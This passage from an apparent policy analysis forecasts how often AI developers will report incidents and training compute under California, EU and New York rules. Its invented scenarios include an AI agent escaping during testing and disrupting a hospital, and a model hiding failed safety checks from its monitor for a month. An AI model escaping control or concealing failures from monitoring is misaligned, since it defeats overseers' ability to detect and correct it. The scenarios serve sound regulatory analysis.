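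A count of zero is quite possible. How much we could learn from it depends on whether developers decide independently whether to report. Suppose that, before the summary appears, a forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance that no qualifying incidents occurred in 2026 and a 30% chance that there were four. If each incident independently has a 40% chance of being reported, all four would go unreported only 13% of the time. A count of zero would then raise the forecaster's estimate of the chance that no qualifying incidents occurred from 70% to 95%.

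But lawyers at different companies read the same statute and know how California applied it to the breach. If there is an even chance that they all read the definition narrowly enough to exclude all four incidents, a count of zero raises the figure only to 81%. Several reports from different developers would be more informative, because they would show that developers treat some incidents as covered.

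### Three invented incidents

The three examples below apply the reporting condition with the invented figures used earlier. A confidential report costs the developer $10 million. A developer that stays silent and is caught loses $50 million in contracts and has a 20% chance of paying California's $1 million fine. The expected cost of silence is therefore $50.2 million times the probability of detection, so reporting is cheaper if that probability is above about 20%. All three incidents clearly meet the legal definition.

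In one scenario, an AI agent escapes during testing and disrupts a hospital's computers. This delays treatment, which injures a patient. The hospital's security team keeps records of the intrusion and calls the police. The probability of detection is 90%.

**Many staff know.** A developer uses a model for its own research. For a month, the model hides failed safety checks from the monitoring system, and the developer concludes that this raised catastrophic risk. Nobody is hurt. The clean-up involves 100 people in several teams. If employees speak out as often as assumed earlier, the chance of detection is 63%.

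**A small team knows.** The same thing happens, but five engineers find the problem and fix it over a weekend. The chance of detection is about 5%.

| Incident | Expected loss from silence | Is reporting cheaper? | Starting rate | Chance of a report to California in 2027 (author's judgement) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside victim | $45 million | Yes | 63% | 80% |
| Many staff know | $32 million | Yes | 60% | 55% |
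| Small team knows | $2.5 million | No | 30% | 20% |

The forecast for the hospital attack starts at the midpoint of the upper half of the range for large employers' injury reporting. It rises by 15 percentage points because the victim can trace the attack and a large developer's lawyers know the reporting rule, whereas many of the employers did not know theirs. Cutting the remaining omissions by a tenth, to account for the effect of California's suit, brings the forecast to 80%.

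The other two estimates start at 60% and 30%, the top and bottom of the range for events that stay inside a company, and both drop ten points for first-mover reluctance. The suit then raises the second estimate from 50% to 55% but leaves the third at 20%, because it gives five engineers little reason to think anyone would find out. The engineers may also never tell the company's lawyers, in which case the state gets no report even though nobody decided to conceal anything.

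Each estimate could easily be wrong by 15 percentage points. The closest thing to a check is California's allegation about OpenAI. If 27 of more than 80 losses of control became public, the company disclosed at most about a third, which is between the second and third estimates. But the agreement may be a coincidence, because that figure describes one company's public statements about events it mostly had no legal duty to report.

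The second estimate depends most on what developers learn from OpenAI's experience. If developers' lawyers now expect a report to cost $40 million, because an attorney general might use it in court, reporting is cheaper than staying silent only when the chance of detection is above 80%. The developer with 100 informed employees would then save money by staying silent, while the one that harmed the hospital would still report.

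The estimates apply only to incidents that someone at the company has discovered, so the share of all incidents reported to the state will be lower. METR has told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

Real incidents will often be less clear than these. If there is an even chance that the company's lawyers decide a case of deception falls outside the definition, the second estimate drops to about 28% and the third to 10%. Some of these failures to report would be lawful, which is another reason why few reports would not necessarily mean low compliance.

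The EU's larger fines could change the third case, provided that the model is already on the European market. For a developer with a turnover of $20 billion, a 20% chance of the maximum fine adds $120 million to the cost of staying silent and being found out. If five people know about the incident, the expected loss from staying silent is $8.3 million, still less than the cost of reporting. If seven people know, it is $11.5 million, and reporting becomes cheaper. A 30% chance that the developer reports the small-team incident to the AI Office is therefore a reasonable estimate, though this is again a judgement.

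## Forecast for compute reports and registration

Compute reports should be among the easiest to file. A developer plans a large training run months ahead and knows roughly how many operations it will use, whereas an incident can take it by surprise. Outsiders still struggle to tell whether a compute report is missing, because they can only roughly estimate a model's training compute.

### The federal duty, 2023 to 2025

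President Joe Biden created the first such duty on 30 October 2023 with Executive Order 14110. It directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies that were training or planned to train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The companies had to describe how they protected the model from theft, who held its weights, and how it performed when testers tried to make it misbehave. Anyone who acquired, built or owned a large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

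The order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president demand reports, inspect company records and take sworn testimony to make sure industry can supply the national defence. The department argued in the Federal Register (2024), the government's official journal, that makers of weapons, satellites and security software increasingly depend on AI. The department said the government therefore needed to know which models existed and how reliable they were.

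On 26 January 2024, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. It later said it had collected information through the survey, but did not say how many companies answered or what they reported. The Defense Production Act generally keeps such answers confidential.

In September 2024 the bureau proposed to replace the one-off survey with a routine:

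1. Each quarter, a company would notify the bureau of any training run above 10²⁶ operations, or any new cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, that it had under way or planned for the next six months.
2. The bureau would send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer.
3. If an answer was incomplete, the company would have 14 days to correct it.
4. A company with nothing further to report would have to confirm this every quarter until it had done so seven times in a row.

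The two thresholds fit together. A cluster of that size, running at 40% of its theoretical speed, would perform 10²⁶ operations in 29 days.

The bureau expected the reports to take 5,000 hours a year in total and thought between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. Split among 15 companies, that is about eight weeks of work for one person at each, so the work of filing would have given them little reason to refuse. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the bureau had issued a final rule, and the quarterly duty never took effect.

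### What a year without published data can show

Nobody can calculate a compliance rate from this episode, because the bureau published neither how many reports it received nor how many were due. Very few may have been due, because the bureau wrote in the same proposal that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", citing public estimates by the research group Epoch AI. But companies also had to report their plans, which outsiders could not count.

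Most of the surveyed companies probably answered. The bureau had written to them by name, so it would have noticed a missing reply. It also decides on export licences that many technology companies need, and clinical trial sponsors similarly filed most reliably when they wanted something from the agency in charge. But this is an inference from how firms behaved elsewhere, and it doesn't extend to companies that the bureau had failed to identify.

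The repeal of the compute reporting duty is equally uninformative. Researchers could see filings fall after the Treasury stopped requiring ownership reports, but compute reports were confidential while they were required, and developers no longer had to file them after the repeal.

### Notifying the EU

The EU's duty covers more models because its threshold of 10²⁵ operations is a tenth as high. The two-week deadline can start before training ends because large runs take considerable planning, according to *Recital 112*, DATUREX's reproduction of part of the AI Act's preamble.

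A provider gains little by not notifying the Commission about a well-known model. Under *Recital 113* (DATUREX, 2024), the Commission can designate the model without being notified, and a panel of scientists can alert the AI Office to models it may have missed. The provider would then have the same duties as if it had notified the Commission, and might also be fined.

Large companies complied more often than small ones in most of the older regimes, but early signs from Europe suggest the opposite. In March 2026 an AI Office official said that some smaller providers had been forthcoming while larger ones had hesitated to share information, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in the news service MLex. Mätzler described the period as very cooperative, which is consistent with the official's account if providers attended meetings willingly but held back documents. The official spoke more than four months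 before the Commission could fine anyone.

The required summaries of training data give a rough idea of how well providers comply with a related duty that outsiders can check. On the day enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin had assessed 39 summaries and listed another 20 as missing (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*). If providers owed only those 59 summaries, they had published 66% of them. The true compliance rate may be higher, because some of the missing summaries may not have been due. For example, OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, which may not need its own if it is a modified version of Luna.

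### Registering in New York

New York's register is only starting up. In September 2026, Governor Hochul announced the first full-time employee of the new oversight office, DIGIT. He is its deputy director, Marc Gilman, who had been head of compliance at an AI security company (Spangler (2026), *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November, and large developers have until 1 January 2027 to register.

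A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate unit to enforce the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the unit had a leader but was still hiring, and gives no number of registrants. An early count would be a poor measure of compliance, since many American companies waited until the last weeks to file their ownership reports.

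The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) lists the contents of the disclosure statement, which do not include a compute figure. But the office can require more information (Davis Polk, 2026), so it could ask for a compute figure without a new law.

Two features of the law should encourage developers to register. Developers may not operate without a current statement, so registration resembles a licence. They also share the office's costs, which gives those who register a small financial reason to report any developer that doesn't. If the office cost $5 million a year and ten developers paid equal shares, each would owe $500,000. If one failed to register, the other nine would owe about $556,000 each.

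### How outsiders estimate training compute

Outsiders have two main ways to estimate a model's training compute. If they know the model's size and how much text it learned from, they can use the approximation

operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

where parameters are the model's adjustable numbers and tokens are the fragments of text. Leading developers rarely publish either figure, so outsiders often have to work from the hardware instead:

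operations = chips × peak speed of each chip × share of peak speed achieved × seconds

Suppose a developer trains a model on 20,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second. If the chips achieve 40% of that speed for 116 days, or about 10 million seconds, the total is 8 × 10²⁵ operations. That is below the American threshold of 10²⁶, which the run would reach if it lasted 29 days longer.

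Outsiders are usually unsure of every number in this calculation. Epoch AI treats even its most confident estimates as accurate only to within about a factor of three. The true figure in the example could therefore be anywhere from 2.7 × 10²⁵ to 2.4 × 10²⁶, a range that includes the threshold. The table assumes a 90% chance that the true figure is within a factor of three of the estimate, and an equal chance that it is above or below.

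| Outside estimate | Range | Chance that the model exceeds 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10²⁵ | 1 × 10²⁵ to 9 × 10²⁵ | 4% |
| 8 × 10²⁵ | 2.7 × 10²⁵ to 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 37% |
| 2 × 10²⁶ | 6.7 × 10²⁵ to 6 × 10²⁶ | 85% |
| 3 × 10²⁶ | 1 × 10²⁶ to 9 × 10²⁶ | 95% |

A model estimated to have used 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP almost certainly exceeds the EU's threshold, but the estimate can't show whether its developer must register in New York. Estimates can therefore reveal a missing report when a model is far above a threshold, but are of little use when it is close.

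### Chip sales, cloud bills and company accounts

Chip makers and cloud companies know how much hardware each customer has bought or rented. Their records can show that a developer lacked the hardware to train a large model, but can't easily show that a developer with enough hardware trained one. In the example, the developer could instead have used its 20,000 chips over the 116 days to train ten models of 8 × 10²⁴ operations each, or to answer customers' questions.

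Investor filings have the same weakness. At $2 per chip-hour, reaching the threshold of 10²⁶ operations costs about $140 million. A company that spent $20 million on computing last year was therefore well short of it. A company that spent $5 billion could have crossed it many times, but its accounts would not show which models crossed it.

The 2023 order would have given the government a better check because, when a developer rented its computers, both the developer and the cluster's owner would have reported the same hardware. Tax authorities get much more accurate returns when a third party also reports the income. The EU's AI Act and the three state laws do not require cluster owners to report.

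### Compute spent after the first training run

Developers increasingly improve a model after its initial training, and New York's law and the federal proposal count that work differently. New York's threshold includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes, according to the amended act published by the New York State Senate. The federal proposal applied to any single "training run" above 10²⁶ operations. A developer that used 7 × 10²⁵ operations at first and 2 × 10²⁵ in each of two later rounds would have used 1.1 × 10²⁶ in total. New York's law would cover it, but under the federal proposal the developer could have argued that no single run exceeded the threshold.

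Even a developer that wants to comply with New York's law has to decide what counts as training. In reinforcement learning, generating a model's many attempts at a task can take more compute than learning from them. If generating them accounts for two-thirds of the compute in the later rounds in this example, and the developer's lawyers classify it as ordinary use of the model, the total falls to about 8.3 × 10²⁵ and the duty no longer applies. A similar problem arises when one model writes text to train another, because the EU AI Act's preamble counts the compute used to generate that text, but New York's definition does not mention it.

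Developers can also disagree about what counts as one operation. Chips mostly multiply two numbers and add a third, and the federal proposal specified that this counts as two operations. New York's definition has no such rule, so a developer that counted this step as one operation would halve its total.

A model that receives regular updates may cross the threshold without anyone noticing. The engineers who schedule the updates may not know about the legal threshold, and the lawyers may not know how much compute each update adds. This kind of omission is more likely at a company that has never had a covered model than at one that registered years ago.

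### Staying just below the line

Firms in other fields adjust their size to avoid regulation. American listed companies face stricter disclosure and governance rules once the shares held by outside investors are worth more than certain amounts. In *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (2024), Ewens, Xiao and Xu found that unusually many companies sat just below those amounts. Spain's tax authority has a special unit that monitors firms reporting more than €6 million in revenue. In *Under the Radar* (2018), Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez found that firms clustered just under that limit. The clustering was stronger in industries whose transactions leave more of a paper trail, where the unit's scrutiny was a greater threat.

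An AI developer could stay below a compute threshold by ending a run early, training a smaller model on a larger one's answers, or choosing a counting method that gives a lower total. The leading developers have little reason to do so in New York, because a single model above 10²⁶ operations is enough to make them register, and they would fall behind their rivals if they kept every model below that level. A company has the most reason to do so if its largest model would otherwise end up slightly over the threshold.

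New York made one other way of avoiding the RAISE Act harder when it amended the law. The state replaced a compute-based definition of a "large" developer with one based on revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The revenue test includes affiliates, so a company cannot escape it by moving its AI work into a small subsidiary. But the law still applies only to developers with a model above the compute threshold, so a company could still avoid it by undercounting the model's training operations.

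Researchers would have trouble detecting this behaviour. Spanish firms report revenue in exact euros, so a cluster just below €6 million stands out. If ten developers each stopped at 9 × 10²⁵ operations, a factor-of-three error would scatter outside estimates of their compute between 3 × 10²⁵ and 2.7 × 10²⁶, hiding the cluster.

### How likely each group is to file

The estimates below are for 2027. They assume that the law covers the developer or model, except for in-house models in the EU, where coverage is disputed. The probabilities in the last column are the author's judgement.

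| Filing | Starting rate | Main reasons for adjusting | Chance of filing (author's judgement) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large known developer registers in New York by the end of January | 94%, safety frameworks and major UK companies' statements | Cheap form; works like a licence; public list | 97% |
| Large known developer notifies the EU of a released model | 66%, EU training-data summaries | Fines now possible; silence hides little | 90%, but 70% within two weeks |
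| Smaller or foreign developer notifies the EU of a released model | 66%, as above | Less legal staff; weaker ties to European regulators | 50% |
| Foreign developer with enough revenue registers in New York | 12%, foreign companies' ownership reports | Few firms, so the office can write to each; fines hard to collect abroad | 40% |
| Any developer notifies the EU of a model kept in-house | 60%, top of the range for facts known only inside a firm | Even chance that lawyers decide the duty does not apply | 30% |
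| Firm whose only covered model is in-house registers in New York | 45%, middle of the same range | Registering would reveal the model's existence | 40% |

If eight large developers each independently have a 97% chance of registering, there is a 78% chance that all eight will. One could therefore quite possibly be missing from New York's list, more likely because it disputes whether the law applies to it than because it has decided to defy the law.

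The estimates for smaller and foreign developers could easily be wrong by 20 percentage points, and each covers very different firms. A small European company that already talks to the AI Office might have a 65% chance of notifying it, and a Chinese developer with no European office perhaps 35%. According to the newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce*, 29 organisations had signed the EU's Code of Practice by early 2026, with Meta and Chinese developers notably absent.

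A leading developer that has already registered in New York could secretly train a model for in-house use without filing anything new there except its confidential summaries of internal-use risk, because the state registers firms rather than models. In Europe, it would have to notify the Commission of each model separately, if that duty applies before release. Outsiders could not estimate the compute of a model they had never heard of, so employees would be the most likely to reveal it.
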